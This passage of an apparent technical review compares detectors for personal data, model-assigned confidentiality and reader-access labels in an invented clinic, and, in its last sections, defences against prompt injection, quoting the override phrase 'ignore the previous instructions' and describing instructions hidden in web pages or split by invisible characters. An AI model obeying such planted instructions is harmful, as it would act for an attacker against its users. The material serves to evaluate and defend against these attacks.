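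### Privacy Filter on familiar and unfamiliar text

OpenAI's own results for Privacy Filter are much higher than its score on REDACT. On PII-Masking-300k, a synthetic benchmark in six languages, de Bourcy and colleagues measured a precision of 94.0% and a recall of 98.0%, for an F1 of 0.960. These scores are calculated over tokens, and the F1 calculated over spans was 0.926.

The researchers also published a corrected score, because the filter often flagged genuine personal data that the benchmark's makers had failed to label. A stronger model, GPT-5.4, reviewed the disputed spans and judged about 10,000 of them to be missing labels. People checked 100 of these decisions and agreed with all of them. Leaving those spans out of the errors raised the F1 to 0.974. The researchers tried the same procedure on items the filter had missed, but kept the original labels because people agreed with GPT-5.4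 only 85% of the time. The procedure could raise the filter's precision but could not reveal further misses.

On secrets in program code, the filter had a recall of 96.5% and a precision of 74.7%, so about a quarter of the tokens it marked as secret were not secret. The F1 for exact spans was only 0.617, because the filter often found part of a credential but marked the wrong start or end.

de Bourcy and colleagues then measured how much the filter depends on nearby words. They generated about 1,200 short English examples for each of three conditions. In one, words such as "my home landline number" came before the personal data. In another, the words came after it, and in the last there were none.

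| Recall | Clue before | Clue after | No clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-mail addresses | 100% | 97.4% | 96.2% |
| Phone numbers | 91.9% | 57.4% | 31.8% |
| Dates | 89.4% | 49.6% | 22.0% |
| Secrets | 70.8% | 41.6% | 36.1% |
| Addresses | 41.4% | 36.8% | 21.4% |
| All categories | 86.3% | 70.5% | 58.4% |

An e-mail address is recognizable by its format, but a phone number without context is just a row of digits. This matters for spreadsheets and logs, where the explanation may be in a column heading far from the value. The filter's recall falls as that distance grows, as it did in a set of examples where a user says that "marigold" will stand for an electricity account number and gives the number much later in the conversation. The researchers suspect that the training data had too few such cases. The filter's design may also contribute, since each token attends to at most 128 tokens on either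 side.

The filter can also mask too much. In a sample e-mail in OpenAI's announcement, it masks a product's launch date, although OpenAI defines the date category as covering only dates that identify a private person. De Bourcy and colleagues warn that the filter may miss uncommon names and flag public figures, and that it does not guarantee anonymity or legal compliance. They recommend testing it on an organisation's own text first and keeping human review in fields such as medicine, law and finance.

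An outside evaluation supports that advice. In *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, Uppala (2026) tested the filter, without further training, on 32 datasets in 14 languages, counting only exact span matches as correct. On six English or mostly English datasets, Uppala also tested Presidio, a version of GLiNER, and GPT-4o.

| F1 by dataset | Privacy Filter | Presidio | GLiNER | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
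| AI4Privacy (general, synthetic) | 0.855 | 0.431 | 0.577 | 0.543 |
| Nemotron (general, synthetic) | 0.559 | 0.438 | 0.538 | 0.478 |
| Kiji (customer support) | 0.596 | 0.430 | 0.349 | 0.420 |
| Gretel (finance) | 0.554 | 0.388 | 0.502 | 0.576 |
| SPY (medical questions) | 0.464 | 0.273 | 0.498 | 0.702 |
| SPY (legal questions) | 0.453 | 0.285 | 0.502 | 0.587 |

The filter scored far higher on data from AI4Privacy, which made the benchmark OpenAI used in its own tests, than on anything else. It beat Presidio on all six datasets, but GPT-4o beat it on medical, legal and financial text. Outside finance, the filter's weakness was mostly precision, the share of its flags that were correct. It found 82% of the personal data in the medical questions, but 68% of its flags were wrong, as were 54% in English customer-support text. Uppala calls figures like these false-positive rates, although that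 term normally means the share of harmless text that is wrongly flagged.

### Why scores fall on new text

Some of the fall comes from a difference in definitions. SPY, a synthetic collection of medical and legal questions, has labels only for details about the person asking. If that person mentions a doctor by name, the filter flags the name, which counts as a false alarm. De Bourcy and colleagues measured a token F1 of 0.545 on SPY, which rose to 0.962 after they trained the filter on a tenth of the dataset's training examples. With so little training, the filter probably learned mainly whom and what SPY's labels cover, rather than much about language in general.

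Other errors occur because formats and customs vary between places. Across several datasets, Uppala found an average F1 of 0.78 for e-mail addresses and 0.76 for phone numbers, but only 0.49 for postal addresses and 0.40 for people's names. Unlike e-mail addresses, which look alike everywhere, names and postal addresses follow local customs, and a model best recognises the customs that were common in its training data.

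The evidence on how well the filter handles different languages conflicts. Uppala measured an F1 of 0.038 on Farsi, which uses the Arabic script, and 0.027 on Ukrainian, which uses Cyrillic, and advises against using the filter for languages outside the Latin alphabet. Yet de Bourcy and colleagues at OpenAI reported 0.878 for Arabic and 0.895 for Russian. The two studies tested different languages and used different kinds of text. The OpenAI team generated text full of many kinds of personal data, while Uppala used a general benchmark for recognising names and counted only the names of people. Text in such benchmarks tends to name public figures, whom the filter is supposed to leave alone. Even in English, the filter's F1 on this benchmark was only 0.397. The Farsi and Ukrainian scores are therefore poor estimates of how the filter would handle a customer's e-mail in those languages, but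 they are low enough to justify testing it before relying on it.

Organisations can often close the gap by training on their own examples. Uppala trained XLM-RoBERTa, an older multilingual model with 340 million parameters, to mark text as personal or not. It outperformed the untrained filter after about 500 examples of general English text, and after 100 in French, German or Spanish. On medical questions it needed about 1,000. The comparison favours XLM-RoBERTa, because Uppala accepted any overlapping span from it but required exact spans from the filter. With only 100 examples, XLM-RoBERTa reached an F1 of 0.634 when trained to mark text as personal or not, but only 0.360 when trained to label 17 separate types. A gate that needs only the label "contains personal data" can therefore be trained with fewer examples.

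### Benchmarks disagree about what counts as personal data

A low score may reflect the dataset more than the detector if the definition of personal data changes from one dataset to the next. *PIIBench* (Jha, 2026) merged ten public datasets into one benchmark and tested eight older systems on it. But 29% of all marked items in the merged data are tags from company financial reports, such as revenue and total assets, which few people would call personal data. Presidio had the highest F1 of the eight systems, 0.139, although it found none of these tags.

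Hsu and Berlin at Cisco examined the disagreement. They wrote definitions for 12 kinds of identifier, including phone numbers, passport numbers and bank accounts. Each definition sets out what belongs in the category, how much evidence the text must give, where the span starts and ends, and what to do in borderline cases. They then had GPT-5 Mini relabel two public benchmarks, AI4Privacy and Nemotron, using these definitions.

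In five categories of AI4Privacy (credit cards, driving licences, passports, social security numbers and tax numbers), between 59% and 86% of the positive examples were positive only under the original labels. For example, the original labels mark a passport number in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!", although the sentence doesn't mention a passport. A word naming the category appeared in 54.2% of the examples that were positive under both sets of labels, but in only 0.24% of those positive only under the original labels.

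In Nemotron, by contrast, the new labels agreed with most of the old ones but added many IP addresses, the numbers that identify devices on a network. About 29% of the positives in that category were new, and nearly all of these were addresses inside a longer web link, which the original labels marked only as a link.

The new labels can also be wrong. Hsu and Berlin asked two other models, GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5, to judge 50 disputed examples in each category. On the five AI4Privacy categories, the judges agreed with the new labels in 68% and 72% of cases. Some of the rejected examples were identifiable after all, such as a number in the distinctive format of Swiss social security numbers. On the added IP addresses, the judges agreed with the new labels almost every time.

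Hsu and Berlin then trained a detector with only 141 million parameters on 1.12 million examples from 77 datasets, all relabelled in the same way. They scored the same outputs from it and its rivals on AI4Privacy twice, once with each set of labels.

| Recall on AI4Privacy | Cisco, new labels | Cisco, original labels | Best rival, new labels | Best rival, original labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card numbers | 97.6% | 95.5% | 68.5% | 57.3% |
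| Driving licence numbers | 90.9% | 30.6% | 72.3% | 18.5% |
| Passport numbers | 96.7% | 74.0% | 82.5% | 19.7% |
| Social security numbers | 92.3% | 23.7% | 49.4% | 12.6% |
| Tax numbers | 85.4% | 39.4% | 63.7% | 24.3% |

The Cisco detector's recall on social security numbers is 92% or 24%, depending only on who labelled the test. The new labels give it an advantage because it trained on labels written to the same definitions. But it also had the highest recall in nine of 14 comparisons under the original labels, which it never trained on. It takes a median of 20 milliseconds per text on one graphics card, compared with 174 for Privacy Filter.

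An organisation that wants a model to label personal data therefore has to write its own definition before any accuracy figure means much. It has to decide, for instance, whether a company's switchboard number or the last four digits of a card count as personal data. The Cisco detector flags organisations' phone numbers and leaves the decision to a later step, while Privacy Filter is supposed to ignore them.

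### Why a tiny false-positive rate matters

All the recall figures in the Cisco table come from a setting that allows very few false alarms. As with secret scanners, a detector can show high precision on a benchmark full of identifiers and still wrongly flag a lot of ordinary traffic.

Hsu and Berlin therefore set the thresholds using 100,000 real conversations between people and chatbots from WildChat, a public collection. For each detector and category, they chose the lowest threshold at which the detector wrongly flagged no more than 0.1% of the conversations, or about 100. They then compared recall at these thresholds, because without a common limit a detector could achieve higher recall simply by flagging more. Under the new labels, one rival, a version of GLiNER from the company Fastino, found 57% of credit card numbers at the 0.1% limit and 82% at a 0.5% limit. The limit applies to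 each category separately, so a system that checks all 12 could wrongly flag up to 1.2% of conversations in total.

Suppose an organisation checks one million messages, of which 1%, or 10,000, contain personal data. Its detector has a recall of 0.77, the same as Claude Sonnet 4.6 on REDACT's most sensitive tier.

| | False-positive rate of 5% | False-positive rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive messages found | 7,700 | 7,700 |
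| Sensitive messages missed | 2,300 | 2,300 |
| False alarms | 49,500 | 990 |
| Precision | 13% | 89% |

At a 5% false positive rate, a reviewer would see more than six false alarms for every real find. At 0.1%, nearly nine in ten flags would be correct. Both figures assume the detector misses 2,300 messages, though in practice it would probably miss more at the stricter setting.

The example uses 0.77 only to indicate scale, because REDACT measures recall per item, not per message. If a message contains three items and the detector finds each with a probability of 0.77, independently of the others, it finds at least one in 98.8% of cases, which is enough to label the message correctly. It finds all three, which a tool that masks personal data must do, in only 46% of cases. Real misses tend to cluster, since a detector that misses one Hungarian surname will probably miss the next, so the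 two percentages would be closer together in practice.

The same problem appears in real records from an online tutoring service. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (Zhou, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026) examined 115,620 messages from 1,000 mathematics lessons. The service had already masked personal data with a system based on Presidio, which flagged 4% of the messages. The researchers reviewed the results with a language model, while people checked samples of its work and revised its instructions. About 65% of the flagged messages contained a wrong flag, often because the system had mistaken part of a calculation for a driving licence or phone number. Another 201 messages contained personal data that the system had missed. By these counts, fewer than 2% of all messages contained personal data, so most of the system's flags were wrong even though it wrongly flagged under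 3% of the harmless messages.

The team filled the gaps in the transcripts with invented names and details and ran several detectors on the result. Presidio, in its better-scoring configuration, had a recall of 74.7% and a precision of 25.4%. It reported 3,386 false dates, because a fraction such as 4/12 looks like a date. With a simple prompt, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a recall of 76.0% and a precision of 88.7%, and Claude 4.5 Opus had 73.0% and 91.1%. These results may favour language models somewhat, because a language model helped produce the reference labels and invented details.

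Better instructions reduced false alarms but had almost no effect on misses. When the prompt also indicated which messages were part of a mathematical passage, Claude's precision rose to 93.4% and its recall stayed at 73.0%. Gemini's recall rose by less than half a percentage point, and it still missed almost a quarter of the personal data.

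## Judging how confidential a document is and who may read it

A tool can find card numbers or surnames by examining only the text, but assigning a confidentiality label usually requires more information. Anyone who reads a blood test report can see that it is a medical record, but they can't tell from the report which of the clinic's nurses may open it. That depends on who is treating the patient and what the clinic has decided. Labelling the report therefore requires both describing what it contains and deciding who should receive it.

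The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity defines privacy as the appropriate flow of information. Whether a flow is appropriate depends on the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the kind of information and the terms on which it is shared. *PrivaCI-Bench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of doctors, who may share a patient's sensitive records for treatment. Sending those records to the patient's employer would normally be a violation, even though the text would be identical.

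### A clinic with 105 documents

Thornton and colleagues built their Privacy Conductor experiment around this distinction. They invented a clinic with 105 documents, such as prescriptions, insurance claims and staff contracts, and 24 people who might ask for them. Ten are patients, eight are doctors or nurses, and six work in billing, HR or IT. The researchers wrote every label by hand, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then wrote each document to fit its label.

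Two parts of the label affect access. The sensitivity tier describes the content, with separate tiers for public, internal, financial and employment documents, for basic personal details, for ordinary clinical records and for especially sensitive ones, such as mental health notes. The reader list names roles, such as nurse, and not individual people. The clinic also keeps a separate record of which patients and employees each person is assigned to. When somebody asks for a document, the gate makes three checks:

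1. The person's role must be valid in the setting where they are working, so a doctor doing administrative work can't use a doctor's access.
2. The role must be on the document's reader list.
3. If the tier covers information about an individual, the person must have an assignment to that individual.

A nurse can therefore read a patient's lab report only if the reader list includes "nurse" and the nurse is assigned to that patient. With the handwritten labels, the gate permits 259 of the 2,520 possible requests.

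The researchers then replaced the handwritten labels with a model's labels and changed nothing else. The model received each document's title, type, subject and full text. It also received definitions of the tiers and roles, and brief guidance such as sending clinical records to clinical staff and financial records to billing. The team tested six models and ran one, Claude Opus 4.8, with and without extended reasoning.

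| Labeller | Tier correct | Reader list correct | Forbidden requests granted | Permitted requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78% | 55% | 40 | 31 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no extended reasoning | 83% | 57% | 44 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82% | 52% | 64 | 34 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84% | 30% | 39 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 23% | 9 | 100 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83% | 80% | 11 | 26 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 82% | 69% | 16 | 36 |

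All seven configurations assigned confidentiality tiers fairly well, but their reader lists ranged from mostly right to mostly wrong. Raw counts of wrong decisions are hard to compare because there are almost nine forbidden requests for every permitted one. With Sonnet 5's labels, the gate granted 2.8% of the requests the policy forbids. With GPT-5.4's labels, it granted only 0.4% of them but refused 39% of the requests it should have granted, which would make the system nearly useless for staff.

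Many wrong reader lists did no harm. If a model wrongly adds nurses to a list, the mistake matters only when a nurse assigned to that patient asks for the document.

The models also made different kinds of mistakes. The Anthropic models wrongly added roles 2.0 to 4.5 times as often as they wrongly left them out, while GPT-5.4-mini left out more than it added. A clinic that switched from one model to another would therefore change its access policy without anyone deciding to. GPT-5.4 matched far fewer reader lists than its two smaller versions, so a larger model was not necessarily more accurate.

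The tier scores are less impressive than they look. A simple table giving the usual tier for each document type would have been right for 100 of the 105 documents (95%), more than any of the models. Of the 21 types, 19 each had a single tier, and the models had access to the type. Most of the models' errors were on records that mix clinical and financial material. Even the tier depends partly on conventions the clinic has to set, such as whether an insurance claim that names a diagnosis counts as clinical or financial.

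### Tracing wrongful releases to the reader list

Because the gate is ordinary code, Thornton and colleagues could find out which part of a label caused each wrongful release. They restored one part at a time to its handwritten value and reran the gate.

The researchers traced the cause of each wrongful release by correcting one label at a time. Suppose a model put an insurance claim in the wrong tier and also wrongly added nurses to its reader list, and the gate released the claim to a nurse. If the gate still releases the claim when only the tier is corrected, but refuses when only the reader list is corrected, then the reader list caused the release. The researchers found that the reader list was the cause of every wrongful release.

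This result depends partly on how the gate works. The tier determines only whether the requester needs an assignment, and five of the seven tiers require one, so confusing a clinical record with a financial one can't change any decision. A tier error could cause a release only if the model marked a private record as public or internal. If the gate instead let billing staff read everything in the financial tier, some of the same errors could have released records.

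### Five runs, five different policies

Thornton and colleagues had each configuration label all the documents five times with identical input, then counted how many of the 2,520 access decisions differed between runs.

| Labeller | Decisions that changed | Of these, requests the policy forbids | Forbidden requests granted, lowest to highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 115 | 66 | 34–57 |
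| Claude Opus 4.8, no extended reasoning | 108 | 73 | 21–52 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96 | 68 | 46–64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 124 | 62 | 25–39 |
| GPT-5.4 | 40 | 0 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 28 | 2 | 10–12 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 13 | 9 | 13–17 |

If the clinic labels its documents once, its access policy depends on which run's labels it keeps. If it labels them again at each request, the same nurse may get a record in the morning and be refused it in the afternoon. GPT-5.4's decisions changed between runs only for requests it should have granted. GPT-5.4-nano was the most consistent, but most of its decisions that changed were about records it should have withheld.

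The gap between the two companies' models is hard to interpret. The researchers set the OpenAI models to temperature zero where they could, but ran the Anthropic models at their default settings, which allow more randomness. Users can't change the temperature on two of the Anthropic models. The OpenAI models' outputs still varied between runs.

Labeling each document five times and keeping the most common answer did not reliably reduce wrongful releases. Opus 4.8 made 33 this way, barely fewer than in its best single run, while Sonnet 5 made 66, more than in any of its five runs.

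Taking a majority vote over several runs reduces errors that a model makes occasionally but increases errors that it makes in most runs. If a model wrongly adds a role to a list in 20% of runs, independently each time, a majority of five runs will add it only about 6% of the time. If the model adds the role in 60% of runs, the majority will add it about 68% of the time. Both Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 tended to grant too much access, and voting can't correct a tendency that the runs share.

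### Rulings from real court cases

The researchers invented the clinic's policy, so they also tested the models on rules they hadn't written. They used 214 disclosures of health information from court cases in PrivaCI-Bench that concern HIPAA, the US health privacy law. This test had no gate. Each model read the facts of a case and answered whether HIPAA permitted the disclosure, prohibited it or did not apply.

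GPT-5.4-mini did best, with 87.8% of its answers correct. But only 20 of the disclosures were prohibited, and it labeled 11 of those permitted. A model that never answered "prohibited" could have scored 90.7% by getting every other case right. With so few prohibited cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to three quarters. The prompt also left out the articles of the law that applied, so the models had to rely on their training.

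Li and colleagues found a similar divide in older models, which were good at identifying who was sending what to whom but less reliable at judging whether the law allowed it.

### Would a written policy help?

Thornton and colleagues conclude that models can describe a document but can't decide who should receive it, because the content doesn't determine the reader list. They think larger models, more reasoning and voting fail for this reason. Their argument is sound within limits. Two clinics could hold identical discharge summaries but have different rules about whether billing staff may read them, and no model could tell from the summary which clinic it was working for.

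But this can't be the whole explanation for the results. With the same prompt, GPT-5.4-mini matched 80% of the reader lists and GPT-5.4 matched only 23%. So the documents and the brief guidance were enough to get most of the lists right, and much of GPT-5.4's trouble must have had another cause. The models also never received the clinic's full rules. A model that did might do much better, and several studies have tested parts of that idea.

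Some studies put the access rules in the prompt and let the model decide each request. *ACCESS DENIED INC* (Fazlija, Orlov and Sikdar, 2025) tested seven models on an invented company where only an employee, their supervisor and the HR department may see that employee's data. The best model, Grok-2, handled 95.5% of authorised requests correctly but only 65.5% of unauthorised ones, even though the records were neat rows of data. All seven models are now old. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025) trained small models on an organisation's roles. In one set of tests, accuracy averaged 84%, but the models accepted 26% of requests from roles that lacked permission.

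*LLMAC* (2026) reports the most favourable figure, 98.5% accuracy, for a model that applies role, attribute and ownership rules together. But high accuracy can be misleading when most requests should be refused. In Thornton and colleagues' clinic, a gate that refused every request would be right 90% of the time.

Another approach is to have a model translate the written policy into code, which a gate can apply the same way every time. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, tried this on 372 written access rules. To pass, the code had to run, meet style rules, allow a request it should allow and refuse one it should refuse. With a single prompt, the model's code passed for 15.3% of the rules. A longer process that split each rule into parts, checked the terms against an approved list and tested the code raised this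 to 50.3%.

A typical mistake was to change "the assigned nurse" to any nurse, which in a clinic would give the whole nursing staff access to every patient's chart. Some failures weren't dangerous, because code could fail on style alone. But 60% of the rules that depended on ownership lost that condition with the single prompt, while none did with the longer process.

The written policy can itself be the problem. In *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control*, Sarghaleh and Hazrati (2026) took explicit restrictions of the form "only X may do this" from five public policies. One of the researchers and three language models each turned these restrictions into rules for a gate that refuses every matching request. The researchers then checked every possible request against the whole policy. They found that 16 of the researcher's 23 rules and 63 of the models' 109 rules blocked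 something the policy allows.

Most of these rules accurately copied a sentence from a policy, but that sentence applied only within its own section, and a rule elsewhere granted access to someone else. For instance, one section might allow only doctors to read treatment notes, while a later one might let auditors read everything. Uncorrected, the rules would have withheld between 16% and 78% of all the access that the policies grant. These errors block legitimate work rather than leak data, and an exhaustive check can find them before anyone uses the rules. But a model that reads the policy one sentence at a time would make the same errors as the person did.

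Models seem better at checking a rule against its source. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026), researchers inserted 650 errors into a set of access rules, such as a wrong role or a permission changed into a prohibition. A model that compared each rule with the original sentence found 94.6% of the errors. It checked only whether the sentence states the rule, so it would miss a conflict with another section.

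A written definition helps some models judge content more than others. *To Redact, or not to Redact?* (Larooij and Graus, 2026) tested models on 4,502 sentences from Clinton White House documents. The models had to find internal advice and opinion given before a decision, which US agencies may withhold when people request records under the Freedom of Information Act. Qwen3.5 9B, a small model that runs on an office computer, found 45.8% of the protected sentences when the prompt only named the legal exemption. With the legal definition and a set of reasoning steps, it found 74.6%, but its precision fell from 70.8% to 54.2%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash found 80.8% without the definition and 77.8% with it, perhaps because it had already learned the rule in training.

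A model is unlikely to know a company's private rules in advance, so a written policy should matter more for company documents, but those rules can be vague. *RedacBench* (Jeon, Kim and Shin, 2026) gave eleven models 514 real e-mails and essays, each with a security policy, and asked them to remove whatever the policy protects. One policy covers all "strategic business, financial, operational, legal, and diplomatic information", which could include most of an executive's e-mail. GPT-5-mini removed the most sensitive statements, 80.9% after two passes, but kept only 37.6% of the harmless ones. Some harmless statements were lost because cutting one fact from a sentence often removes others, so a model that only had to label the text might do better.

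A model is more likely to label documents correctly if it has a specific and consistent written policy. The direct test would be to give a model a clinic's or company's complete policy and ask it to list who may read each document in a set, but none of these studies did that.

### How well people agree, and what kappa measures

Accuracy figures measure how closely a model's labels match labels that somebody treated as correct. If two careful people would label the same document differently, a model's label that differs from one of theirs isn't clearly wrong.

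The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items that two people label the same way, but they would agree on some items even if they guessed. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each person assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

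Percentage agreement and kappa can differ widely. When Vats and colleagues had two people check 510 items from their REDACT benchmark, the checkers agreed on the sensitivity tier 90.5% of the time, but kappa was only 0.25. By the kappa formula, chance agreement must have been about 87%, which happens when nearly all the judgements are the same. The table below uses invented counts for 1,000 items that give the same two figures, assuming each person judged whether the existing tier was right.

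| | Second person: tier right | Second person: tier wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First person: tier right | 885 | 48 |
| First person: tier wrong | 47 | 20 |

The two people agree on 905 items, mostly because both accept nearly everything. At least one of them objects to 115 items, but both object to only 20 of them. Their lack of agreement about which items to reject lowers kappa. If each had accepted half the items and rejected half, the same 90.5% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.81.

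Some statisticians think kappa understates agreement on lopsided data like this. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* points out that two experts may both accept most items because most items are fine, and kappa discounts that agreement as chance. So the REDACT figures show that the checkers rarely objected to the same tiers, not that the tiers are close to random. The checkers differed even though the benchmark has written rules for close cases, such as telling nationality from ethnicity.

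With official records, kappa can be higher even when people agree less often. In *Providing More Efficient Access To Government Records*, Baron, Sayed and Oard (2020) had two lawyers who were experts in this area mark which paragraphs an agency could withhold as internal advice. The 447 paragraphs came from the same White House files that Larooij and Graus later used. The lawyers agreed on 372 of them, or 83%. Because their labels were more evenly split, chance agreement was about 50%, and kappa was 0.67.

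Many of the 75 disagreements concerned talking points for officials about to speak in public. Courts have disagreed about whether such notes count as internal advice. After discussing the paragraphs, the two lawyers agreed on every one, with the first changing 60 labels and the second 15. A model trained only on the first lawyer's original labels would have learned from 60 labels that the lawyer later changed, and a model tested on them would have been marked wrong for giving the revised answers.

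Even this task was easier than deciding whether to release the paragraphs, because Baron and colleagues only asked their lawyers to describe them. Since 2016, US law has also required agencies to release such material unless they can foresee that doing so would cause harm. The researchers left that test out because it depends on agency policy and current events, which a reader can't find in the document.

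People agree far more when they look for items on a list. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) audited a large collection of scanned documents for eleven kinds of sensitive data. The instructions told annotators, for example, to count home addresses but not business ones. Five annotators judged whether documents contained anything sensitive, and their agreement was 0.918 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of the measure for more than two people.

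The result was very different for internal documents from the agrochemical company Monsanto that came out in a lawsuit. In *Sensitive Information Detection* (2020), three annotators attended a workshop on the case and then labelled 1,073 sentences for several types of sensitive information. All three agreed on only 66% of the sentences, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.33. A model tested against the majority view would often have had to match a label that one of the three had rejected.

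Members of the public also disagree about what is private. Meisenbacher, Klymenko and Matthes (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?*, asked 677 people in 45 countries to rate texts from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely private). The 250 texts included work e-mails, medical questions, online confessions and restaurant reviews, and about 55 people rated each one. Their agreement was 0.39 on Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that can be used when each person rates only some of the items. Thirteen language models rated the same texts on the same scale.

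The models' ratings came very close to the average person's, but they matched individual people's ratings no better than those people's ratings matched each other. The models tended to rate texts as more private than people did. The three OpenAI models' ratings agreed almost perfectly with one another, at 0.98. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that a label is right, because they may all give the same ratings even where many people would disagree.

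A labeller that matches the average view may suit a public website but can fail the person whose data is at stake. Some test collections allow more than one right answer. *A Sensitivity-Aware Test Collection for Search Among Personal Information* (2026) describes a set of e-mails from a defunct technology company, labelled from the viewpoints of two fictional people with different attitudes to risk, so the same message can be safe to release for one but not the other.

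The clinic experiment has the same uncertainty, because only one person's labels served as the standard and nobody knows how often a second expert would have written the same reader lists. Some of the models' apparent errors may be reasonable choices that the first expert didn't make. That can't explain the differences between five runs of the same model, because the researchers compared those runs with one another rather than with the expert's labels.

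## Labelling text and tools as trusted or untrusted

An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted. A system can set the label based on where the data came from, regardless of its content, or by checking the data for instructions aimed at the model.

### Labels from the data's origin

Agents reach GitHub repositories through GitHub's server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. An optional setting makes the server label what it returns by origin. According to Microsoft, which worked with GitHub on the feature, the server labels files and issues from public repositories "public" and "untrusted", and those from private repositories "private" and "trusted".

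These labels mark the stranger's issue in the GitHub attack described earlier as untrusted, however innocent it sounds. Labelling this way also needs no language model, so it adds almost no computation.

But the rule mislabels text in both directions. The server marks every file in a public repository as untrusted, even if the project's owner wrote most of them, and this restricts what an agent can do after reading one. Private repositories can also contain text from people the organisation has no reason to trust. If an employee pastes a customer's e-mail into a private issue, any prompt injection in that e-mail is labelled "trusted". The label also doesn't show whether text is accurate, so an outdated page of instructions in a private repository gets the same label as the current one.

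Finer labels would avoid some of these errors. GitHub's server puts one label on each whole result, but Microsoft's format also allows labels on individual fields. A mail server could use that format to mark a message's body as untrusted and its arrival time as trusted.

### Content detectors on ordinary text

A content detector reads the text itself. Some detectors are fixed rules that search for phrases such as "ignore the previous instructions". Others are small classifiers trained on examples of attacks. These are often built on DeBERTa, an older language model. A general language model can also act as a detector when prompted to judge each text.

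Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, ran all of these on the same texts. The attacks were 263 direct injections, which address the model openly, and 250 indirect ones from InjecAgent, a benchmark of attacks hidden in tool results. The harmless texts included 750 ordinary requests and the 339 sentences of the NotInject test set, which are harmless but contain words common in attacks. An example of such a sentence would be a question about how to make a spreadsheet ignore the previous row.

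| Detector | Direct attacks found | Indirect attacks found | NotInject sentences wrongly flagged | Ordinary requests wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple fixed rules | 14.4% | 0% | 1.5% | 0% |
| DeBERTa classifier from ProtectAI | 41.4% | 66.0% | 42.8% | 3.9% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 (classifier) | 22.8% | 0% | 6.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini as judge | 82.9% | 67.2% | 4.1% | 0.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 75.7% | 93.2% | 3.5% | 0% |

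The DeBERTa classifier flagged 145 of the 339 NotInject sentences, which suggests that it had learned to recognize the vocabulary of attacks more than their purpose. A second DeBERTa-based detector flagged the same share. An agent that refused to store whatever these detectors flagged would fail to save many of its user's notes about computer security.

The fixed rules flagged only five of the sentences, but they rarely flag any text. They found one in seven direct attacks and no indirect ones. A larger set of rules flagged 62% of the indirect attacks, but this was because its scanner for leaked passwords and keys reacted to credential-like strings in the attack texts. Its rules for injections found none of these attacks.

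The prompted models offered the best balance but missed between 7% and 33% of the indirect attacks. The attack texts were also fixed in advance, and detectors do worse against an attacker who adapts to them.

Claude Haiku 4.5 raised no false alarms on the 750 ordinary requests or on 750 invented memory entries. By a common statistical rule of thumb, zero errors in 1,500 trials is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.2%. At that rate, false alarms could outnumber real attacks if attacks are rare.

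### Filtering web pages before a model reads them

In *Decision Models as Retrieval Gates Against Injection and Pollution*, Ghadamyari and Habibi (2026) tested a kind of detector that takes less compute. A decision model takes a text and some questions, each with a fixed set of possible answers, and returns a score for each answer without writing any text. The researchers placed one called Kev-4B between a search system and the language model that answers the user. For each page the search returned, they asked Kev-4B whether the page instructs an AI and whether it is filler or written to mislead.

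The test uses 1,000 public Reddit threads, each turned into a web page with an added instruction. Some instructions were in plain view, and others were in places such as invisible text or an image description. All were harmless, such as an order to insert a marker word or promote a product, and a program could check whether the answering model, Llama 3.1 8B, had followed them. The table covers the 986 questions for which the search returned the page with the attack. "Cleaning" means removing hidden elements, standardising unusual characters and asking the model to cite a source for each sentence.

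| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless instruction pages dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Only a warning in the prompt | 27.9% | – |
| Cleaning | 13.6% | – |
| Cleaning and Kev-4B | 5.7% | 2.2% |
| Cleaning and Kev-4B with a stricter threshold | 2.9% | 27.4% |
| Cleaning and Llama 3.3 70B as judge | 0.4% | 18.3% |

The last column counts pages with instructions for human readers, which a detector can easily mistake for attacks. At its normal threshold, Kev-4B dropped four of the 186 pages. The sample is small and the pages came from only eight templates, so the rate on real websites could be quite different. The stricter threshold halved the number of successful attacks but dropped about twelve times as many of these pages.

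The much larger Llama judge stopped nearly every attack, but it also dropped almost a fifth of the harmless instruction pages. It took 1.15 seconds per page, compared with 0.076 seconds for Kev-4B, and cost about ten times as much. Kev-4B is therefore a useful filter, but it can't be relied on to label a page as trusted, because an agent that trusted every page Kev-4B passed would still have obeyed 56 of the 986 attacks.

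The test also shows that a detector should read the page as it arrived, before any cleaning. Cleaning stopped every instruction in hidden page elements, but it made another trick more effective. Some attack pages had invisible characters between the letters of the instruction. These garbled it for the answering model too, and only one of 109 such attacks succeeded. After cleaning removed the characters, 35 of 109 succeeded. Kev-4B also separated attacks from other pages better when it read the page's original code than when it read the extracted text.

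### Errors in the training labels

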